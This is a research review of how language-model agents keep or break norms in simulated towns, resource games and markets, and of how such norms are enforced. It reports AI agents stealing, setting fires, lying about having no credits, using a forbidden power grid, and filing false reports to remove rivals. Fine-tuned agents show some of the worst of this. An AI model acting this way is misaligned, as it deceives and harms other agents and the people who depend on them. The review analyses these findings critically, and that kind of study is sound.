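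The instructions also made the law somewhat ambiguous. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. The role descriptions encouraged the intelligence specialist to take what it could and recommended physical confrontations to the conflict mediator. A note on the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that treated the town as a story could read this wording as some permission to play a criminal. Akkil and colleagues also list deception among the forbidden acts, but the constitution and instructions they reprint do not ban lying.

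### Five towns

In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. All five towns had the same ten roles, starting resources and rules.

| Town | Crimes | Violations per 100 actions | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 4.6 | 0 |
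| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 or 237 | Differed by model | 3 |

The crime totals come from the company's announcement, but the paper's breakdown of crimes in the mixed town adds up to 237, not 352. The paper also lists 28 fires for one arsonist in one passage and 56 in another. The totals are therefore rough, but no plausible correction would make those for the Claude and Gemini towns similar.

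Obeying the law did not ensure an agent's survival. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they all died within a week because they neglected the actions needed to stay alive. The Gemini agents all survived despite breaking the law constantly.

The Grok town lasted about four days. On the first evening, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, saying "Pay for that", and Anchor punched back at once. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor, said that tax evaders should pay first, and stole Anchor's credits. Anchor then threatened Flora. By the end of the day, five agents had committed violations. Blackbox and Flora both presented their attacks as punishment, and making an exception for enforcement encourages this pretext.

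The first four towns started out the same except for their models, so the differences between them must come from the models or from chance. Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the general pattern was consistent, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps. But the detailed figures describe only one run per town. The agents in a town also reacted to one another, so one early punch could affect everyone's record, and we can't treat the ten agents as ten separate tests of a model.

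The Claude town looks like a success for unenforced rules, except that some of its agents tried to get credits by fraud. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 percent of them in favor, and added 32 articles to the constitution. But when Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the record of credits, they found 18 in which a Claude agent falsely claimed to have none left, typically while begging others for one. That was the most of any town, followed by seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, since one lie sent to five agents counted five times and the Grok agents were active for only four days. The Claude agents never stole credits, so the narrow version of the norm would not have covered what they did.

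### The mixed town

Agents behaved differently when they lived among other models. The table gives violations per 100 actions.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

The drop in Grok's violation rate is by far the largest change. The three Grok agents took 2,277 actions in the mixed town and committed ten violations, nine of them by Blackbox, the intelligence specialist. At the Grok town's rate, they would have committed about 105. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, compared with none expected at the Claude town's rate.

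All three of Claude's violations were part of one quarrel. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had burned down the home of a Claude agent called Kade twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole its credits twice. In the Claude town, where nobody had set fire to its house, Kade had taken 1,826 actions without a violation.

Kade broke the town's law by taking credits from Flora, an arsonist, because the law made no exception for victims. Under a non-interference norm that allows sanctions, however, this was closer to enforcement than to unprovoked theft. It was poor enforcement because Kade was both victim and judge. It also didn't work, since Flora set more fires on the twelfth day than on the fourth.

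Emergence AI's announcement mentions twice that Claude agents turned to crime in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but it leaves out the fall in Grok's violations. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo's (2026) report in *Fortune*, mentions neither change. It ranks the single-model towns, and its only comment on the mixed town is that agents there disagreed and debated the most. The figures better fit the conclusion that a badly behaved model may behave much better among different models. Someone who read only the announcement would conclude instead that mixing models corrupts the well-behaved ones.

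Akkil and colleagues report both changes and call the pattern "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. They attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority" in the mixed town, but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description is right if we count agents, because Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations, and none of the other eight agents committed more than nine.

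But the Grok agents may not have adopted a norm. Much of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation, and a Grok agent in the mixed town had only two other Grok agents to fight with, so fewer fights would escalate there even if no agent cared what the others thought of violence. To show a norm in Bicchieri's sense, Akkil and colleagues would need evidence that the Grok agents expected others to obey the law and refrained from violence for that reason.

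The agents' roles also differed between the towns. Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town but only three in the mixed one: the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini ran the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, whose instructions told it to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". Part of the fall in Grok's rate, and part of Gemini's high rate, could therefore come from the distribution of roles. Akkil and colleagues' only comparison within a single role suggests that the model matters more. Kade, the risk researcher, committed violations in 3.6 percent of its actions when it ran on Grok in the Grok town, and in 0.07 percent when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. But because the town changed along with the model, this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the other agents.

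The models were also fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. Akkil and colleagues chose cheap ones because running ten agents for two weeks is expensive. Grok ran without extended reasoning. Claude may have had an advantage, because Claude Sonnet is a mid-range Anthropic model, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are small models.

Most importantly for a non-interference norm, the agents' final goals didn't clearly conflict. Their instructions gave them all the same ultimate aim, to live, explore, thrive and find fulfillment, and each role added its own ambition, such as mapping the world or building a living culture. The mixed town is therefore evidence about how different models live together, but much weaker evidence about whether agents with incompatible goals would leave one another alone.

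### How much scarcity explains

All five towns started equally poor, so comparing them can't show the effect of scarcity. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) varied scarcity directly. It put four copies of the same model in a 13-turn simulation, where each needed 12.5 units of power to survive. The copies could draw on a shared battery and could also take ten units at a time from a city grid. Their instructions said that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that using it was forbidden and harmed people, but the simulation did not penalize copies that used it.

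When power was scarce, each copy started with ten units and the battery held another ten, so all four could survive by taking 2.5 units each. In the other two conditions, each copy started with 15 or 30 units and needed no more. Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, with ten runs per condition. The table gives the average number of times per run that a model's four copies used the forbidden grid.

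| Model | Scarce | Moderate | Abundant | Survival when scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 34.3 | 24.7 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 27.6 | 19.7 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 45% |

The three models that broke the rule most did so more often when power was scarce, but they also broke it often when they had more power than they could use. The largest increase for any model under scarcity was about 12 violations per run, a third of the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku under scarcity. For six of the 11 models, the number of violations didn't change significantly with the supply of power.

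Even under scarcity, most violations weren't needed for survival. Using the grid once left a copy with 20 units of power, enough to last the whole simulation. Four violations in total would therefore have saved every copy, but Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged nine per copy. Its instructions were to survive by maintaining its power, and it seems to have kept collecting power long after its survival was certain.

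Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never touched the grid, but fewer than half of its copies survived scarcity. The totals imply that the copies emptied the battery, so some must have taken more than the 2.5 units they needed. None gave power to another copy. They obeyed an explicit ban on harming people, but no rule set a fair share of the battery, and they didn't work one out for themselves. More than half died because they lacked such a share, which in the terms of a non-interference norm is an entitlement baseline.

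The study provides limited evidence about whether agents restrain themselves toward each other, because the forbidden act hurt imaginary hospital patients rather than other agents, and all four agents were copies of the same model with the same goal. It mainly tests whether a model obeys a rule it could safely break.

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to discourage violations without outside enforcement. After an agent used the grid, its next instructions included a statement that it felt strong guilt and an impulse to make amends. Under scarcity, this cut violations from 36.0 to 8.2 per run for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Agents began to apologize and to offer each other power. The effect is similar to raising k, the sensitivity to a norm in Bicchieri's formula, and it suggests that a developer could raise k with little effort. Mentioning guilt in the standing instructions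 worked about as well for Gemini, at 8.5 violations, but much less well for Qwen, at 20.8, and some agents planned to violate the rule and then atone. An owner whose agent competes with others would still have a reason to leave guilt out of its instructions.

For comparison, Masumori and Ikegami simulated a world with no rule against killing another agent for its energy. When two starving GPT-4o agents met, they attacked in most trials. In runs with up to 60 agents, on a grid where food kept growing back, GPT-4o agents attacked only occasionally and often shared their energy. Scarcity thus had a strong effect on GPT-4o, but GPT-4.1-mini didn't attack in either setting.

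Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a sign of a survival instinct, but another of their tests casts doubt on this. They told agents to fetch a treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of the starvation trials, obeyed every time, while GPT-4.1-mini, which had never attacked, refused to cross in two thirds of trials. If a drive to survive had caused the attacks, the models that killed for energy should also have been the ones to avoid the poison. The evidence is weak, with only about six trials per condition, but it suggests that a model's willingness to harm another agent is separate from its reluctance to die.

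### Peace under one ruler

Agents that rob one another when no rule is enforced don't always keep doing so. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would escape from Hobbes's state of nature in the way he described. This early simulation gave nine agents running on GPT-3.5 some land and food, and let them farm, trade, donate or rob each day. In all four runs of the basic version, the agents began by robbing one another and ended up under a single ruler.

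Hunger was a poor reason for the early robberies, because each agent ate one unit of food a day and farming its ten units of land produced five on average, though yields varied widely from day to day. The instructions gave agents a desire for social status, and many wanted more than they needed. Winning a fight brought both status and loot.

The rules of the simulation then made a single ruler very likely. An agent facing a robber could resist or concede. If it conceded, it permanently became the robber's subordinate, along with any subordinates of its own, so the number of independent agents could only fall. Dai and colleagues see the outcome as evidence that language models can reproduce Hobbes's social contract, but almost any agents that sometimes conceded would eventually have reached the same outcome.

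The peace that followed was also not a norm of mutual restraint, because a superior could still rob its subordinates, who weren't allowed to refuse. The agents at the bottom were safer from one another only because they had all given up their protection against the agent at the top. No agent donated in any run. This arrangement is closer to Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle economy, where the strong take from the weak, than to Hume's justice, which relies on mutual expectations.

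### Changing what the agents want

The experiments described so far mostly compare models. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, kept the models fixed and changed their goal. Five small open models shared a world for 30 rounds. Each model used energy for every word it generated, and larger models used more. A model gained energy by answering quiz questions, called jobs in the simulation, and shut down if its energy ran out. Another model could revive it by donating energy. Each model had to maximize its own energy in the competitive setting and the total energy of all five in the cooperative setting. There were five runs per setting.

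In the basic version of the competitive setting, no agent donated anything. In the cooperative setting, one small model, Gemma4-E4B, used 29 percent of its actions to donate. Nearly all of the group's donations went to the two largest models. Reviving these models helped them but not the group, because they used energy faster than they earned it. The largest model stayed active for an average of 10.4 rounds instead of 5.2, but still ran out of energy. Gemma, which had always survived in the competitive setting, shut down in two of the five cooperative runs.

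Selfish goals didn't lead to much open aggression. In one version, an agent could spend ten energy to sabotage a job so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only one model, Qwen3-8B, did this, four times in all and only in the competitive setting. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn and gained it nothing, so an agent told to maximize its own energy had no reason to do it, even if it gave no weight to the others' interests. The rarity of sabotage is therefore little evidence of restraint. Agents interfered far more often in *ClashBench*, where they had something to gain from it.

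Competition affected the agents' messages more than their actions toward each other. At the start of each round, every agent recommended an action to all the others. In the competitive setting, agents more often steered several rivals toward the same job, whose reward would be split among those who solved it, while planning to do something else themselves. Some agents also asked for donations, although their own goal gave them no reason to donate. Such messages, like the false pleas of poverty in the Claude town, let agents gain at others' expense without openly attacking them.

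Scarcity again had less effect than one might expect. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, the three small models still survived every competitive run, possibly because a shorter list of jobs took less energy to think about.

Across these studies, violations differ most by model, and that difference is also the best supported. Scarcity makes some models behave considerably worse and leaves others almost unchanged. The surrounding population may matter as much as the model, since Grok's violation rate fell tenfold among different neighbors, but this evidence comes from three agents in one published run. A better test would put the same model in the same role in several towns and change only its neighbors. To test a norm among agents with different goals, it would also have to give the agent a goal that differs from its neighbors' and that it could advance by robbing them.

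## Who bears the cost of enforcement

The agents in Emergence AI's most violent town could have voted to delete offenders, but they never did. Some agent has to impose the penalty that a rule sets, and that agent often loses more than it gains.

Suppose eleven agents share a large processor pool, and the freight company's agent keeps killing the others' jobs. Any of the other ten could stop this by collecting evidence and getting the freight agent's account suspended, which would use time and computing capacity worth 2. Each of the ten would then lose fewer jobs, a benefit worth 1 to each, so the group would gain 10 and give up 2. But the agent that acts gives up 2 and gains only 1, while the other nine each gain 1 without doing anything, so no agent acts alone.

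*Second-order free-riding* means keeping the norm while leaving others to enforce it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providers of a public good, whom cooperators that don't punish can exploit. These free riders harm nobody directly, but Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, explain how they can leave a population open to cheats. As long as everybody cooperates, agents that would cooperate even with cheats earn as much as agents that would punish them, so the lenient agents can spread. Once they have taken over, nobody punishes a cheat that arrives.

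The problem doesn't arise if one agent has enough at stake. If most of the killed jobs belonged to the drug company's agent, so that a suspension was worth 3 to it, it would give up the 2 itself. A violator that harms every agent a little is therefore harder to stop than one that repeatedly harms the same one.

### Sharing the cost

Any three of the ten agents could split the cost of enforcement and still gain, since each would contribute 0.67 for a benefit of 1. But each would rather be one of the seven that contribute nothing. The agents could agree to enforce the norm only if all ten pledge 0.2. If the other nine pledge, the tenth gains 0.8 by pledging and nothing by refusing. However, a single agent that is offline or secretly allied with the violator can then block enforcement. Requiring only five pledges of 0.4 avoids this, but gives each agent a reason to leave the pledging to five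 others.

A shared fund could collect the money in advance, as a condition of using the pool. This works if somebody can shut out agents that don't pay. If nobody can, the agents have to enforce the fee as well as the norm.

The agents could also take turns suspending violators. Over ten violations, each agent would lose 2 once and gain 1 ten times, for a net gain of 8. An agent that skips its turn avoids losing 2 but forgoes the 1 it would have gained from the suspension. If a missed turn ends the rotation for good, an agent does better by taking its turn as long as the discount factor from one violation to the next exceeds a threshold slightly above 0.5. Rotation is therefore fragile when violations are rare. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, agents would start skipping their turns if violations came less often than about once every 70 days. A violator could also wait for the turn of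 an agent that is too weak to act or about to be deleted by its owner.

Rewarding agents that keep the norm avoids the need to punish anyone, but the total cost grows with the number of agents that comply. Paying eleven agents 0.5 a day costs 5.5 every day, even if none of them would have misbehaved. It may be cheaper to reward the punisher. If every agent leaves a deposit, a fine of 3 on the violator could cover the punisher's cost of 2 and leave it a profit of 1. But profitable punishment gives agents a reason to make false reports. Henrich and Boyd cite an earlier finding that punishment that profits the punisher can spread at first but stays at a modest frequency, presumably because extra punishers gain nothing once there are a few.

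The simplest arrangement is a central enforcer, such as the pool's operator, which could charge each agent 0.2 and handle the suspension. The agents would no longer have to persuade one another to act, but they would have to trust an operator that could suspend innocent agents just as easily and may hesitate to suspend its largest customer.

### Punishing those who do not punish

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran simulations in which agents could sustain a norm without a central enforcer by also punishing those who failed to punish violators. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt these simulations and found that the result was fragile.

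In Axelrod's first model, the norms game, each of 20 agents gets repeated chances to defect. Defecting gains an agent 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the others. The agent knows beforehand how likely each of the others is to see it defect. An agent that sees a defection can punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. An agent defects if the chance of being seen is below its *boldness*, and its *vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with occasional random mutations.

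Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations each and got three kinds of outcome. He nevertheless concluded that the norm would usually collapse, and Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this in 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. Vengeful agents lower their own scores each time they punish, so more forgiving agents replace them, and bold agents then do well.

Axelrod's second model added a *metanorm*, which let agents also punish those they saw ignoring a defection. This punishment again reduced the target's payoff by 9 and the punisher's by 2. The norm took hold in all five of his runs. Galan and Izquierdo also found that it almost always held after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in their longer runs.

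The norm collapsed because it had deterred defection so well. When all the agents are vengeful, they evolve to defect only if the chance of being seen is below about 2.4 percent. An agent that happens to see such a defection can safely ignore it, because others are just as unlikely to notice that it did nothing. Forgiving agents then spread because they avoid the loss that comes with punishing. Since they also stop punishing others for doing nothing, vengefulness keeps falling until agents again benefit from defecting at a higher risk of being seen.

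Galan and Izquierdo then varied the assumptions.

| Change to the metanorms model | What happens to the norm |
|---|---|
| None | Usually collapses, but slowly |
| Mutations a tenth as frequent | Collapses much sooner |
| Penalty for not punishing, and its cost, cut to a tenth | Collapses quickly |
| Pairs of agents compete at random, and the winner leaves a copy | Collapses almost certainly |
| Temptation raised from 3 to 10 | Holds in almost all runs |

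A stronger temptation to defect helps because agents then defect often enough for others to notice who fails to punish. Cutting the penalty for not punishing is probably the most realistic of these changes. People may complain to a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom complain to those who let it pass. In the original model, though, an agent could gain 3 from defecting in a round but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.

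The metanorm also depends on Axelrod's assumption that a single number determines both how readily an agent punishes defectors and how readily it punishes those who let them off. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* points out that if the two can vary separately, evolution minimizes the second. This makes sense because punishing a non-punisher also lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and mostly benefits others. A developer could build an AI agent that always does both, but its owner would save money by stopping it from punishing non-punishers.

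### Stable rules can be bad rules

This kind of enforcement can work whether or not the rule is useful. Suppose the agents in the pool punish any agent that runs a job at noon, and any agent that fails to join in the punishment. If the penalties are large enough, every agent stays idle at noon, even though all would do better without the rule.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilize almost any behavior in a group, whatever its other consequences. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses this result and notes that the rule a group ends up with depends on accidents of its history. Among AI agents, a rule that lets established agents rob newcomers could be as stable as a norm of non-interference. So even if agents enforce a rule for years, that doesn't show the rule is good for them, let alone for anyone else.

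Simple pricing programs have shown how punishment can protect a harmful rule. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which programs learned by trial and error to set prices in a simulated market. The programs kept prices above the competitive level, at their customers' expense, and started a temporary price war to punish any seller that cut its price. They settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with the same settings.

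### Refusing to deal

An agent can punish a violator without attacking it, by refusing to trade with it. This may lose the punisher nothing and may even protect it from being cheated. But if the freight agent has robbed only the drug company's agent, and the bank's agent still earns 1 a day from trading with the freight agent, the bank's agent would lose that income by joining a boycott. Boycotts also have little effect on an agent that needs only processors and buys nothing from the others.

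*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) presents a model in which boycotts and similar collective punishments deter wrongdoing without a central enforcer. It gives medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and merchant guilds as historical examples of order without one. Collective punishment is difficult in such settings because people disagree about which acts are wrong and so don't punish the same ones.

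Suppose the freight agent sells overnight processing time to the drug company's agent and the bank's agent, and could withstand losing one customer but not both. The drug company's agent objects when the freight agent kills jobs, while the bank's agent cares only about leaked data. If each boycotts only over its own complaint, neither boycott works. If both instead follow a public list of wrongs that includes both acts, each joins some boycotts over acts it doesn't mind and gets help against the acts it objects to. If each customer loses 1 unit by joining a boycott and a victim loses 3 units from a wrong, an agent that joins two boycotts for every wrong it is spared still comes out 1 unit ahead.

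The agents can therefore disagree about what is wrong, as long as they share a classification that protects each of them well enough to be worth supporting. The classification also has to be clear, because an agent that boycotts alone takes a loss and achieves nothing. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that law can coordinate enforcement only if its classifications are unambiguous. This favors the narrow version of the non-interference norm, whose violations are mostly events that a log can record. A ban on "unreasonable use of the pool" might be fairer in some cases, but two agents could easily read it differently.

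A public list doesn't remove every reason to free-ride. In a market with two customers, each knows that the boycott will fail unless it takes part. With a thousand customers, any one of them could secretly keep trading with the violator without making the punishment much lighter. To deter this, the others would have to treat secret trading as a wrong too, which brings back the weakness of metanorms.

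Language models seem to need the rules in writing. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija et al., 2026) tested whether a newcomer could learn a group's hidden rule from the way the group treated it. The newcomer, which ran on the small model Gemma-3 4B, discussed exam questions with two GPT-5-nano agents that refused to share their answers whenever it broke the rule. One rule might require replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Across 48 rules, a newcomer that only had a record of past discussions mostly failed to comply, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. Adding a component that edited its messages to fit the group's rules helped a lot, but the newcomer then also copied meaningless habits that nobody enforced. The rules were deliberately arbitrary, and an agent that lost its trading partners after killing their jobs might guess the reason more easily. Still, an unexplained boycott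 could fail because the violator doesn't know what to change.

### How language models punish

Vallinder and Hughes tested punishment in a donor game. Twelve copies of a model met in pairs for 12 rounds, and one member of each pair could give up resources so that the other received twice as much. The more successful half survived to the next generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each model had five runs of ten generations. In a second version, donors could also spend resources to take away twice as much from their partner, so each unit spent on punishment destroyed three in total.

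Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished in 0.06 percent of encounters and ended with more resources, on average, than when it could not punish. Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14.29 percent and ended with far fewer. GPT-4o punished in 1.65 percent, and its results hardly changed.

Claude's agents punished one another in 0.06 percent of roughly 7,200 encounters, or about four times, which is too few to show that they punished wisely. Those punishments can hardly have made much difference by themselves. The threat of punishment may have encouraged cooperation, since the instructions warned agents that others might punish them. Chance may also have played a part, because even without punishment, Claude's agents established cooperation in three runs and failed in two. With or without punishment, agents could also discipline ungenerous partners by giving them less, which saved the donor resources.

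*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted Axelrod's game for seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent could take a test worth about 50 points or cheat for about 30 more. The agents then saw who had cheated and discussed it, and any of them could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. In ten runs, the instructions made all the agents bold and vengeful. In two of these, almost everyone cheated and the agents punished those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that this disrupted order. In two others, a cheater retaliated on behalf of a fellow cheater. In another two, nobody punished anyone.

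Horiguchi and colleagues present their study as evidence that language models can develop metanorms. But Axelrod's metanorm punishes agents that let cheats off, whereas the one these agents developed protected the cheats. The result better illustrates Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can support almost any rule. The agents also had instructions to be vengeful, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen without them.

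The best evidence on second-order free-riding comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Agents chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. If all seven agents were in the same group, a contributor got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it put in. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or take away three. The human figures below come from an earlier experiment with a similar design. Free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

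| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Near 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

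Models trained to reason at length before answering generally contributed less, and several often free-rode. The o1-mini agents mostly avoided the group with sanctions, and some explained that contributing nothing would maximize their own payoff. But o3-mini never free-rode at its medium setting. The figures for its high setting come from a single run.

The success of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o is little evidence that they would enforce a norm, because they had no free riders and mostly gave rewards, which only moved tokens from one agent to another. Mixing them with o1-mini agents would have been a harder test. Enforcement can be expensive. The high-reasoning o3-mini agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have received if nobody had contributed or punished.

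Tests from 2026 give conflicting results on whether punishment increases contributions. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), contributions in one run fell from 46 percent to zero without punishment. With it, they rose from 49 to 56 percent and stayed there, although the agents hardly punished anyone after the beginning. If this held more generally, agents would give up little to enforce a norm. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the option to punish slightly reduced contributions, and that agents punished generous contributors more. People sometimes do this too, in revenge for earlier punishment, but revenge doesn't explain the models' behavior because the punishments they gave were almost unrelated to those they had received.

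*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared punishment with several alternatives. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3, a model that never free-rode in the 2025 public-goods study, traded goods for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen instructed each agent to maximize its own utility and told it that it owed the others nothing. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. The researchers gradually added 16 programs that always cheated. The table shows the honest agents' average total utility.

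| What agents had besides communication | Utility |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 |
| The option to cut ties with cheats | 1,352 |
| A central regulator with automatic fines | 1,288 |
| Nothing | 1,209 |
| A court that hears complaints | 852 |
| The option to pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of costly punishment to agents leaving the punishing to others, but that can't be the whole explanation. If no agent had punished, the market should have done about as well as the one with communication alone, but it was far behind even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived. The agents may have punished each other too much or traded less because they feared punishment. With only one run per arrangement, chance could also explain part of the gap.

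The court's failure is also puzzling, because agents rarely complained even though complaining should have been profitable. A victim paid 1 to file a complaint, received 3 if it won, and was fined an additional 2 if the complaint was rejected. Filing was therefore worthwhile for a victim that expected to win more than 60 percent of the time. Paying victims to enforce a norm may not be enough if the agents are too cautious to file complaints.

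Anagnou and Salge object that in experiments like these, the researchers set the agents' goals. An agent told to maximize its points has a reason to avoid losing them, but an agent that negotiates for a company may have no score that others can reduce. They also warn that a language model may respond to a sanction by apologizing and promising to change, then behave as before.

In Ng and Shen's market, nobody had to punish cheating in trades that both parties handed to a mediator, because the mediator made cheating impossible. Agents used it for 57.8 percent of trades. But it could protect only exchanges that both sides had agreed to make, so this approach wouldn't stop one agent from killing another's job without its agreement.

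## Detecting violations and guarding against false accusations

To stop one agent from killing another's job, somebody has to block the act, or find out who did it and penalize that agent. But an operator that suspends violators also gives every agent a new way to restrict its rivals. Instead of killing the drug company's screening job itself, the freight company's agent can report the drug company's agent for an offense that never happened, and the operator will stop the screening.

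False convictions also weaken deterrence. In the interference game, an agent gains 2 by interfering with a partner that refrains. Suppose the operator penalizes a violator with probability t and an innocent agent with probability f, and the penalty lowers the agent's payoff by L. Restraint is the better choice only if

(t − f) × L > 2

If the operator catches half of all violators, the penalty must be at least 4 to deter violations. If it also convicts innocent agents a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 8. An agent that always keeps the norm then loses at least 2 a round to false convictions. This leaves it with at most 1, which is what it would get if both agents interfered all the time.

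### Reporting a rival to remove it

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested whether language-model agents would misuse reports in this way. They built three environments, each with written norms and 15 rounds of play. In the first, 16 to 64 agents advertised products on social media, and 64 simulated users voted for their favorite posts. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and five simulated users picked the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished in a lake whose stock grew back unless they took too much.

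Half the agents in each run were meant to comply and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to advertising or fishing. They trained the compliant agents on good advice and secure code. Other bad agents got only instructions, which ranged from winning at all costs to getting rivals removed through false reports. At first, the platform permanently removed any agent that another agent reported.

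Nobody had trained or told the fine-tuned agents to misuse reports. In the advertising and chatbot environments, they still filed a much larger share of false reports than the compliant agents did, and the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One agent reported a seller for being a direct competitor, reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Reports were part of the enforcement system, but they were also the only way an advertiser could act against another, apart from sending messages.

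In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A fisher benefits most from the removal of those who overfish, while an advertiser benefits from the removal of any rival, because honest and dishonest rivals both attract votes. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for the rest. Agents instructed to win at all costs, however, filed many false reports in the fishery, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

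Two details may make the abuse look worse than it was. The chatbots had instructions to think about their place on the leaderboard and, in the same sentence, about whether their last opponent had done anything reportable. A report also counted as false if a GPT-5-mini judge had not flagged the accused agent, and this judge missed 20 to 24 percent of the agents that a stronger judge considered violators. But the compliant agents had the same instructions and judge, so neither detail explains the difference between the two groups.

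### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt call removal on any report the *Naive* mechanism, and compared it with four others.

Under *Checked*, a very small language model reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the accused only if this checker finds a clear violation. That stops many false reports, but a liar loses nothing by trying again. If the checker convicts an innocent agent one time in ten, and its errors are independent, ten false reports have a 65 percent chance of removing that agent.

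*Backfire* adds a penalty for reporters. The platform removes any agent whose report the checker rejects. This soon eliminates liars, but also honest agents that make a mistake or whose correct reports the checker wrongly rejects.

*RepVote* uses each agent's past reports to decide how much its next one counts. An agent's reputation is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the checker upheld and f is the number it rejected. A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. The checker examines the case only when this score reaches 2/3. After that, the score goes back to zero and the reputations of all the reporters rise or fall with the verdict. A new agent can trigger a check alone, while one with a bad record needs further reports against the same target.

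*EscRepVote* works the same way, except that each false report costs more than the last. The first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Suppose the freight agent has filed nine accurate reports about various agents and three false ones about the drug company's agent. Under RepVote its reputation is 11/15, or 0.73, so it can still trigger a check with a single report. Under EscRepVote its three false reports count as 18, which lowers its reputation to 11/30, or 0.37. A single report from it can no longer trigger a check, but reports from two agents with the same record still could.

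After three false reports, an agent needs a total of six accurate ones to get back to 2/3 under RepVote and 36 under EscRepVote. Out of 300 reports, it could make 100 false ones under RepVote without ever falling below 2/3, but only nine under EscRepVote.

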